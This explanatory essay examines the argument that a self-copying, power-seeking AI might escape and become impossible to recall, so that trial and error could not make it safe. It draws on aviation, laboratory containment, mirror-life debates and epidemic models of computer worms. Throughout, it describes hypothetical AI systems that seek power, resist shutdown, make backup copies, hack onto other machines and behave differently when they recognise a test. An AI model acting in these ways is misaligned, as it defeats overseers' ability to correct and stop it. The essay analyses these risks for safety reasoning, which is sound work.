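# Self-propagating AI that cannot be recalled, and why trial and error may fail to make it safe

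## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A self-propagating AI is a system that gets working copies of itself running on other machines without human help. Some researchers worry especially about self-propagating AI that also seeks power, meaning that it plans towards goals and tries to gain or keep resources and influence its developers did not intend it to have. People have made most technologies safe through trial and error. Engineers built aircraft, for example, worked out why some of them crashed, and changed the design. The researchers worry that if a power-seeking AI could copy itself faster than anyone could remove the copies, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to change the design.

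The usual source for this argument is a short passage in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the report in April 2021 and posted it as a preprint in 2022. Most of the report is about the broader question of how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith first estimated that chance at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

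### Agents, weights and copies

An AI agent works through a task in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not much of an agent. Current agents are usually built around a language model, with software that lets the model run commands, open web pages or send messages.

Carlsmith's argument concerns agentic planners, which use a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve their objectives. The game-playing program AlphaZero fits this definition, but a thermostat does not, nor does a program that only writes business plans on request. The argument also requires advanced capability and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It has strategic awareness if its model of the world is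 good enough to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown. AlphaGo, an earlier program that plays the board game Go, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original intact and produces a model with the same abilities. To propagate, a system has to copy its weights to another machine and run them there. The second step is an obstacle for the largest models, which need a lot of specialised hardware.

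A system is released when it gains influence outside its developer's test environment. This can happen because the developer chooses to release it, someone steals the weights, or the system escapes by itself, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". Recall means stopping every running copy and preventing new ones. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes because it can trace them and they don't multiply. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can recall it even more easily, by switching it off. Once copies run on other people's machines, someone has to find them before they can be stopped.

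### Why a capable agent might seek power

The main reason to expect power-seeking is called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals should tend to share some intermediate ones, because money, computing power, influence and continued operation help with almost anything. Carlsmith argues that if a system has the three properties above, and some of its misbehaviour comes from planning towards objectives its designers did not intend, then by default we should expect some of that planning to go into gaining and keeping power. He suggests this might include getting extra computing resources, resisting shutdown and making backup copies.

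Many AI failures do not fit this description. Carlsmith imagines a system that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. This failure is harmful and comes from a flaw in the system's objectives, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked engineers who came to remove it from the grid.

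The evidence in Carlsmith's 2021 report is modest. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for seeing their opponents or staying out of sight. The agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because the team that controlled them tended to win. Carlsmith concedes that the setting was very simple and that nobody had trained the agents to leave things alone.

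One objection is that humans plan too, and most of them are not bent on power. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Another objection is that human ambition is a product of evolution, a history AI systems will not share. Carlsmith concedes more here, because developers will be trying to train power-seeking out of their systems, which evolution never did with humans, and they may find it easy. He still has doubts, because such a system would have to plan well about everything else while consistently passing over plans that work by gaining power, which looks to him like "a delicate dance".

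Philosophers have not settled the matter. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the formal theorems cited to support this argument do not establish the kind of convergence it needs. Carlsmith himself lists this step among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he names three prerequisites: agency, long-term motivations, and incentives that make seeking power the system's best option. The incentives depend partly on how likely an attempt is to succeed, so a system that people could easily recall would have less reason to try. The ability to recall a system can therefore affect both whether it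 seeks power and what happens if it does.

### "Stakes of error"

The passage about trial and error comes in the middle of the 2021 report, where Carlsmith gives three reasons why these systems might be harder to make safe than other technologies. People may not understand how the systems reach their decisions, and the systems may hide their faults in tests. The third reason, under the heading "Stakes of error", is that certain mistakes grow.

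Carlsmith writes that when a bridge fails, a plane crashes or a rocket explodes, the harm is "limited, contained, and passive". An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread rapidly and become harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks a power-seeking AI is more like the virus, because it would use its abilities to gain and keep power and might become harder to stop as that power grew. He concludes that this leaves "much less room" for the error part of trial and error. He adds that most technologies that are safe today went through many errors on the way.

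To show what this would demand of developers, Carlsmith compares a bridge, which nobody designs to survive a nuclear attack, with a building that stores a virus able to kill nearly everyone. The building ought to survive one, because even a small chance of such an attack would be too much. He finds the human record in the highest-stakes settings, such as maximum-containment biology laboratories and nuclear weapons facilities, "very far from comforting". In a March 2022 talk he went further and said that no existing laboratory is secure enough for such a virus, though he said only that AI "might be analogous".

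In the original passage, Carlsmith mentions self-copying only in a parenthesis, qualified by "perhaps". The AI he describes is hard to stop because its power is growing, and copying itself is one of several ways it could gain power. His passage would apply equally well to an AI that gained influence through money or persuasion from a single data centre. The argument about self-propagating AI is therefore a narrower and more concrete version of his, and easier to test.

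Carlsmith also does not think a virus captures the whole danger. Elsewhere in the report, he contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist clean-up. He says in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses come closer because selection or design has shaped them to replicate, but they still lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

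### The argument in steps

Carlsmith wrote the passage as prose. With the self-copying made explicit, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that plan towards goals and can foresee what more power would do for those goals.
2. Some of these systems have goals their developers did not intend, and seek power as a result.
3. At least one such system gets released, by decision, theft or escape, before anyone has found and fixed the fault.
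4. The system copies itself onto machines its developers do not control, and the copies make further copies.
5. As the copies and their resources grow, stopping them gets harder, and past some point nobody can recall the system.
6. The system reaches that point before companies, security teams and governments can mount an effective response.
7. Trial and error makes a technology safe only where people can recover from the errors.

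Conclusion: people cannot rely on trial and error to make such systems safe, and have to get them right before release.

The argument combines three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. The first is that the system resembles a virus in that it spreads and becomes harder to contain. The second is that developers cannot correct it by trial and error after release. The third is that it could spread faster than institutions adapt.

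One of these claims can easily be true without the others. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can improve the next version but cannot take back the files already downloaded, so the released model is beyond correction even though it never copies itself. A program might also spread like a virus and then die out when a software company fixes the one flaw it depended on. The claim about institutions compares how fast the AI spreads with how fast they respond, so it could be true of an AI that spreads slowly if the response were slower still. The argument also depends on this claim more than it may seem to, because a problem that gets harder with time does little damage if people deal with it early.

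Only the first two premises are about power-seeking. The premises about copying, growing difficulty and slow institutions could hold for any self-copying program, such as a computer worm, which spreads from machine to machine without human action. A worm has no plans and no view of the world. It spreads because its author wrote instructions for spreading. The premise about recovering from errors applies to any technology.

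A self-copying model that sought power could resist removal and do harm on a larger scale. A capable planner could notice that defenders are after it and change its approach, which a worm does not normally do. Carlsmith also rests the severity of the outcome on power-seeking. He argues that systems that do not seek power may do a lot of harm, but that the power they already have limits it, and they will not try to hold on to that power when people step in. In such cases he finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice the problem and correct it in time. Someone who doubts that AI will seek power can therefore accept that a self-copying model would be very hard to remove without accepting that the result would be a catastrophe on the scale Carlsmith has in mind.

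### What later versions added

Retellings of the passage tend to be stronger than the passage itself. In *Summary*, rileyharris (2023) condensed the report for forum readers and labelled this point "No room for error", but then wrote only that people may be unable to learn from mistakes. Popular reference accounts add the claim that released systems evolve continuously and multiply, possibly much faster than society can adapt.

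"Stakes of error" contains neither addition. Carlsmith says he does not assume that the systems he discusses can modify themselves or keep learning after training. He writes that a virus can spread rapidly, but he gives no rate for AI and does not compare one with the pace of institutions. He comes closest in a later chapter, where he warns that rapid progress in AI would leave the world less time to learn from failures, but that warning is about how quickly new and more capable systems appear, not how quickly one released system multiplies.

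Carlsmith thinks some failures look easy to correct, such as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Others look much harder, such as when a system has hacked its way onto machines in many countries and left an unknown number of copies. He expects that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he says these measures, together with continuing technical work, "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". They could also fail, especially if capabilities rise very fast or competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. The stronger version of the argument may still be right, but it needs evidence about rates of spread and response times, which Carlsmith did not offer or claim to have.

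### Two forerunners

The fear that a machine might act before anyone can stop it is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against the assumption that people can step in at any time and change what machines do because people made them. As evidence, he cited a checkers program that used the record of past games to reset the numerical weights it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

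Wiener allowed that people might eventually come to understand any machine, but he warned that they may understand it too late to control it. People control machines through feedback. A driver sees a wall and brakes, but if the information arrives too slowly, the car hits the wall however good the brakes are. Wiener retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In Goethe's poem, the boy also splits the broom with an axe and ends up with two, a detail that Wiener left out but that fits the modern argument about AI that copies itself. Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one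 they really want.

The same article contains an early case against trial and error. Wiener expected learning machines to help decide when to launch weapons in a "push-button war". He pointed out that nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because getting enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out". The training would have to use war games, and if the scoring in the games did not match what the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In Wiener's argument, the harm is irrevocable because the machine is fast and the weapons are destructive. The argument does not involve machines that copy themselves.

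The idea of confinement had entered the discussion by 1993, when Vernor Vinge published an essay on the "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid. Vinge considered human extinction possible if the singularity "cannot be prevented or confined". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, quotes the essay.

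Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, generalized the point about trial and error in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal because these happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. With an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is "unworkable". He added that institutions and habits developed through experience with ordinary risks might not work for existential ones, partly because nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster.

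Bostrom's catalogue of possible disasters already contains most of the elements of the later argument, but in separate entries. One entry is an engineered "doomsday virus". Another is microscopic self-replicating robots that could consume the biosphere, along with some engineering precautions against an accident, such as making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. A third is a badly programmed superintelligence, which destroys humanity through intellectual advantage alone and does not need to replicate.

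Bostrom's principle is close to true by definition, which limits what it can prove. It applies to the final disaster but leaves open whether people could learn from the smaller failures before it, as engineers did to gain most of what they know about safety. The comparison with a virus is meant to address this possibility. If one escaped system can grow from a local nuisance into something nobody can remove, then a small early error may already be unrecoverable, and the people watching it might not be able to tell.

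## What does trial and error need in order to work?

Trial and error is a loop. People use something, it fails, they find out why, they change it, and they use it again. The loop can break in several places, so the method works only if five things are true:

- The failure is bounded, meaning that it does a limited amount of damage and then stops.
- Somebody notices it.
- Somebody traces it to a cause.
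- The correction arrives before the next exposure, when the same fault could do harm again.
- People are left who can make the correction.

Having survivors is a weaker requirement than having bounded damage. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal met it, although several thousand people died.

These conditions can fail without anything dramatic happening. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) give examples from environmental policy in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Contaminated groundwater can take centuries to recover. American companies were selling more than sixty thousand chemicals, far too many to monitor closely. Morone and Woodhouse began by assuming that regulators had done their job badly, but they found no catastrophe in the United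 States up to that point. They gave part of the credit to regulators who did more than wait for errors to appear.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Commercial flying is the standard example of trial and error working. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60% over two decades.

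A plane crash is terrible for the people aboard, but the damage usually ends there. It is also hard to miss, and a treaty obliges governments to investigate it. But IATA found that, for accidents between 2019 and 2023, governments had completed only 63% of the reports as the treaty requires. The figure was 19% for Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, though weak investigation is unlikely to be the only reason its accident rate is so high.

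The Boeing 737 MAX is a less comfortable example. It had flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. A Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A review by the American aviation regulator (FAA, 2020) found that bad data from a single sensor had set off MCAS. When the pilots corrected the aircraft with their trim switches, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

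Everyone noticed the first crash, but the correction came too slowly. Nine days later, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to work on the software, but the aircraft kept flying. Good Morning America reported that an FAA risk analysis had found a potential for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS. That averages about one every three years, so waiting a few months for new software may have looked tolerable. The second crash happened 132 days after the first.

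People had also missed earlier chances to find the cause. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. In February 2019, a senior FAA official still described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed the pilots.

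The method recovered because the aircraft could be recalled. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, when flight data and wreckage indicated a link between the crashes. Airlines knew where every aircraft was, and none could take off without a crew. The grounding ended 20 months later, on 18 November 2020 (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). By then Boeing had rewritten the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never moves the tail so far that the pilots lose control. FAA staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, which also revealed a very unlikely computer failure that nobody had been looking for.

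Boeing had delivered 2,360 MAX aircraft by the end of June 2026, according to its *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026). In 2019 the FAA stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it restored that power in 2026. Trial and error now seems to be working better. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) describes a rare overheating problem in the engine anti-icing system, which the company identified itself and plans to correct across the whole fleet.

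### A small model

A simple model can separate how fast people learn from how bad a failure is. Suppose the first trial of a new technology fails with probability p₀, and after each trial people learn enough to multiply the chance of failure by r, a number below 1. If the first trial is number 0, trial n fails with probability p₀·rⁿ. With p₀ = 0.2 and r = 0.8, the chance of failure starts at 20% and falls to 16%, then 12.8%, then 10.2%.

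The expected number of failures is the sum of these chances, because a trial with a 16% chance of failure adds 0.16 of a failure on average. The sum is a geometric series, p₀·(1 + r + r² + …) = p₀/(1 − r), which here is 0.2/0.2 = 1. So people who start with a 20% failure rate and learn at this pace should expect about one failure in total.

Let q be the fraction of failures that nobody can recover from. Trial n avoids an unrecoverable failure with probability 1 − q·p₀·rⁿ. The chance of at least one unrecoverable failure is 1 minus the product of these probabilities over all the trials. When the chance of an unrecoverable failure in each trial is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−q·p₀/(1 − r)). For q = 0.001, the result is 0.1%. For q = 0.5, the approximation gives 39% and the exact calculation gives 40%.

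| Chance that the first trial fails (p₀) | Learning factor (r) | Unrecoverable fraction (q) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one unrecoverable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.04% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

The top two rows have the same failure rate and the same speed of learning, but the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 400 times higher when q is 0.5. Even if people learned everything from the first trial, the chance would still be 10%, because the first trial takes place before anyone has learned anything. To bring the chance back to 0.1% with q at 0.5 and the original speed of learning, people would have to make the technology 500 times safer before its first trial.

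Three of the five conditions determine r in the model: how well people notice, trace and correct failures. If they do none of these, r is 1, failures continue at the same rate, and any q above zero eventually leads to an unrecoverable failure. The other two conditions, whether failures are bounded and whether anyone is left to correct them, determine q.

The model is crude. It treats all trials as equally large, although engineers usually start with small ones, where q should be lower. It also assumes that the failure rate only falls, but a new design can raise it, as MCAS did. Finally, the model takes q as an input and doesn't estimate it, while much of the disagreement about self-propagating AI is about how large q would be.

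### What testing can establish

If learning from real failures is too dangerous, developers could test a system until they know it is safe before releasing it. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, describes a limit on how much they can learn this way.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

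That is good enough for many purposes, but not for very rare catastrophes. Motet (2017) gives the example of a safety threshold that requires the chance of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. To demonstrate this through test flights alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Boeing logged nearly 700 hours of flight tests in its certification programme for the 737-7, a recent version of the MAX. If nothing catastrophic happens in 700 hours, the rule of three shows only that the rate is below about one per 230 hours.

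Where trial and error provides too little evidence, regulators also analyse how each part can fail, require backups, cause failures on purpose and draw on the record of earlier designs. These methods work less well when the analysis contains a bad assumption. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to an MCAS failure quickly, although its own simulator test had suggested otherwise. The analysis also depends on understanding the parts, which is harder with a trained AI model.

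Trials also have to resemble real use. Confirming the 0.04% failure rate in the table would take about 7,500 trials without a failure, which is not many for software, but a failure in any of them would have to be harmless. A test environment sealed off well enough to ensure that may not show how the system would behave with access to real machines and money. If the system can recognise a test and behave differently in it, clean trials do not establish its failure rate in real use.

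### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought too much caution was itself dangerous. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against errors. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and fix what goes wrong. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived a test that allowed no errors.

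He also argued that possible harms are endless, and that a society that tries to guard against all of them uses up resources it will need when something unforeseen happens. He called the capacity to recover from the unforeseen "resilience", and contrasted it with "anticipation", the attempt to prevent harm. He added that avoiding a risky technology hurts people too, since poor people suffer most when energy costs more.

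His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a theory. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) sets out the theory's three principles: people can never eliminate uncertainty, the same things bring both safety and harm, and a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Wildavsky called the third principle the rule of sacrifice. He concluded that anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

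He also claimed that richer societies are safer, partly because the risks they took made them rich. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, thought this was right on average but not always at the margin, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

Wildavsky was right about much of this, including that precautions can backfire. In an article on nuclear regulation, he pointed out that each new safety device in a power plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create new dangers. The 737 MAX also supports his view that people learn from use, because two crashes revealed problems that certification had missed.

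But his own premises suggest why his reasoning does not extend to errors that nobody can undo. He defined resilience as overcoming difficulties after they occur, which requires that someone still be able to overcome them. The rule of sacrifice works only if a part can fail without causing the whole to fail. He recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", and accepted that backups help only if they fail independently of each other. A failure that copies itself may start small but does not stay small, and copies with the same fault do not fail independently.

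His scheme also has a gap. He preferred resilience wherever prediction is poor, which would include an unfamiliar technology that might do irreversible harm. Poor prediction makes anticipation less likely to work, but it doesn't make recovery more likely. Short makes a similar complaint about environmental damage, which may be approaching a point beyond which recovery is impossible.

In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and in *Searching for Safety* he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. His criterion was net benefit, which the model above can help apply. If a technology brings a benefit B and an unrecoverable failure would cause harm C, trying it is worthwhile, roughly, when B is larger than C times the chance of such a failure. If that chance is 0.1%, the trial is worthwhile even when the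 harm would be almost a thousand times as large as the benefit. If it is 40%, a harm two and a half times as large as the benefit is enough to rule the trial out.

So Wildavsky's criterion favours trial and error when q is tiny and precaution when q is large. It also requires people who argue for precaution to give reasons to think that q is substantial. Anyone can describe an irreversible disaster, so if a description were enough, nobody could try anything new.

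*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies Wildavsky's principles to AI. It criticises a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed, and concludes that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy because parts of a system need to face risks. This would follow if the risks stayed within those parts, but open-source AI is an awkward example because nobody can recall published weights.

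### When nobody can undo the error

Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators did more than wait for errors. They added protections to limit the damage, assumed the worst where they were uncertain, tested actively and set priorities among the risks. In the model, most of these strategies lower p₀ or q. Two more drastic options for the most dangerous things are to contain them or not to make them.

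Carlsmith imagines an extreme case of containment, a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone. The nearest real equivalent is a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level, where researchers study viruses such as Ebola. The air pressure inside is lower than outside, so air leaks inwards. Filters clean the outgoing air, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in sealed cabinets, and the laboratory decontaminates its waste.

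Accidents happen even under these rules. In December 2003 a scientist in Taipei caught SARS in a level 4 laboratory, apparently while cleaning up spilled waste, and flew to a conference in Singapore before realising they were infected. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, which was subject to the strictest British rules for animal diseases, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought leaking drains were the most likely route.

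In both incidents the physical barriers failed, and people outside the laboratory limited the damage. The scientist infected nobody else, and the British authorities stopped the outbreak by slaughtering animals and restricting their movement. A virus of the kind Carlsmith describes might spread too fast for people outside to contain it, so the barriers would have to be far more reliable. Experience alone could not show that they were, because it would take too long. By the rule of three, confirming that a laboratory has less than a one-in-a-million chance of an escape per year would take three million laboratory-years without one, or 30,000 years for a hundred laboratories.

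Containment also slows research. Work in sealed suits takes longer, and few institutions can afford such a laboratory, so fewer people study these diseases. As a result, some treatments and vaccines probably arrive later than they could have.

Scientists have recently recommended against making mirror bacteria at all. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built from the opposite forms.

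In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against ever creating mirror life. Two of them explain in Think Global Health that somebody could build such an organism within 10 to 30 years, and that it could resist many of the immune defences of humans and other living things. They add that some of the scientists behind the warning had spent years working towards it. Mirror bacteria could infect their hosts and replicate unchecked, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who worked on the underlying report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape could be "devastating for the entire world".

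In the model's terms, these scientists thought that p₀ and q might be high enough to justify stopping before the first trial. Their case rests on theory and on experiments with mirror molecules. *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that mirror bacteria might be much less of a threat than predicted, or no significant threat. The most direct way to find out would be to make some, which the scientists want to prevent.

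Stopping here would mean giving up relatively little. Mirror molecules could be useful in new drugs, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, describes the concern as being about bacteria that can replicate and sustain themselves. A ban on only those bacteria would still allow most of the medical research, though it would rule out using mirror bacteria to produce the molecules cheaply.

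It may be hard to keep research on mirror molecules separate from work on mirror cells, because the research also makes a mirror cell easier to build. In March 2026, BBC Science Focus reported, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that laboratories had already made several of the necessary parts and that further progress could let a wider range of people attempt the rest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, followed by stronger government action and possibly regulation of key enabling technologies. Regulating those technologies would also burden some harmless research.

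A decision not to build something also works only if everyone follows it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific organisations had not imposed one immediately.

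Mirror bacteria are an unusually easy case for abstention because nobody sells or depends on them, and the warning came at least a decade before anyone could make one. Companies already sell AI agents, and their customers would have to give up benefits they have now, so a similar decision about AI would need much stronger evidence that the first serious failure could be unrecoverable.

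## How fast does a self-copying program spread, and when can it be stopped?

An escaped program makes copies of itself, and people find and remove some of them. The program keeps spreading if it makes copies faster than people remove them. Epidemiologists use a simple model of this process for diseases, and computer scientists have applied it to self-copying programs since at least 1991. The model uses only the rates of copying and removal, so it works the same way for a simple worm and for a self-propagating AI.

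### The model

Suppose a program can run on a large number of machines, and let i be the share of them that it has infected. Let β (beta) be the number of machines that one copy would infect per day if all the others were clean and open to infection. Once a share i is infected, only 1 − i of the copy's attempts reach a clean machine, so it makes β(1 − i) new copies a day. All the copies together add βi(1 − i) to the infected share. Meanwhile, people remove a share δ (delta) of the copies each day, which takes away δi. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

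di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

This is the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, so named because a cleaned machine can catch the program again. *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) describes two related models. In the SI model, nobody removes the program, so δ is zero. In the SIR model, a cleaned machine is permanently immune.

Take β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 per day as an example. People remove a tenth of the copies each day, so a copy lasts 1/δ = 10 days on average. While nearly all machines are clean, it makes 0.4 new copies a day, or four over its lifetime. This is the reproduction number:

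R = β/δ

If R is above 1, each copy more than replaces itself and the program spreads. If R is below 1, it dies out.

The same equation gives the speed of early growth. When i is small, 1 − i is close to 1, so di/dt is roughly (β − δ)i. Because i grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, as e^((β − δ)t). It doubles when this factor reaches 2, which takes a time of ln 2/(β − δ), where ln 2 is about 0.69. In the example, the doubling time is 0.69/0.3, or 2.3 days.

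Growth slows as clean machines run out, and stops when people remove copies as fast as new ones appear. At that point β(1 − i) = δ, so i = 1 − 1/R. With R = 4, the infection levels off at 75% of machines. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, uses this formula to project how far an infection would spread if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round of interaction. Even for the most resistant model in the study, R is about 21, and the projected infection levels off at about 95% of agents.

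Suppose a share v of the machines is immune from the start. Early on, only a fraction 1 − v of a copy's attempts can succeed, so R falls to R(1 − v). This is below 1 when v is larger than 1 − 1/R. With R = 4, at least 75% of machines must be immune to prevent growth. The formula is the same as the one for the settled level because an attempt fails whether the machine is immune or already has the program.

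Many self-copying programs never get past this threshold. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known computer viruses had appeared in real incidents, and attributed this partly to many viruses being below the threshold.

A self-copying program can also die out by chance while there are few copies. Let x be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out. Either the copy is removed before it copies itself, with probability δ/(β + δ), or it copies itself first, and then two separate lines have to die out. So x = (δ + βx²)/(β + δ), and when R is above 1 the solution is x = 1/R. With R = 4, a single copy has a 25% chance of dying out, but for ten copies the chance is about one in a million. Once there are many copies, waiting for them to die out by chance is impractical. According to *Epidemics on networks with heterogeneous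 population and stochastic infection rates* (2016), the time before an outbreak well above the threshold ends by chance grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Whether it can be stopped, and how long there is to do it

A higher β raises R and shortens the doubling time. But R depends on the ratio of β to δ, while the doubling time depends on the difference between them, so a program that spreads slowly can be much harder to stop than one that spreads fast.

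| Program | β per day | δ per day | R | Doubling time | Immune share that prevents growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, but people rarely find it | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 7.3 days | 95% |
| The example above | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.3 days | 75% |
| Fast, but people soon remove it | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 8 hours | 17% |

The fast program would alarm people more, but a modest improvement in defences would stop it. To stop the slow one, people would have to protect nearly every machine or get about twenty times better at finding copies, though they would have more time to do it.

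The number of copies that exist when a response begins depends on the program's doubling time. After t days, one copy has become 2^(t/T) copies, where T is the doubling time in days. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that an AI spreading across household devices might have a doubling time of days. If an effective response takes 30 days to begin, one copy becomes 1,024 copies with a doubling time of three days, or about 1.07 billion with a doubling time of one day.

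The second figure holds only if there are enough machines. If only a million could run the program, it would be on nearly all of them after about 20 days, and the last ten days of delay would make little difference. The supply of suitable machines matters a lot for AI because most computers can't run a large model.

Responding sooner helps far more against the faster program. Cutting the delay from 30 days to 15 reduces the program that doubles every three days from 1,024 copies to 32, and the one that doubles daily from a billion to about 33,000. A late start also makes the clean-up longer. If the response halves the number of copies every three days, going from a thousand copies to one takes about 30 days, and going from a billion to one takes about 90. These clean-up times assume that the response brings R below 1. If it doesn't, the copies keep increasing, only more slowly.

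### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red infected computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. A security company had announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft had released a patch eight days later. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) reconstructed the program's spread from the traffic it sent to a large block of unused internet addresses.

The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because every copy worked through the same list of addresses and retried machines that earlier copies had already tried. On 19 July an almost identical version appeared, except that each copy made up its own list, which made β much higher. This version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, peaking at 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to.

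The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft database software that Microsoft had released a patch for six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, which caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures.

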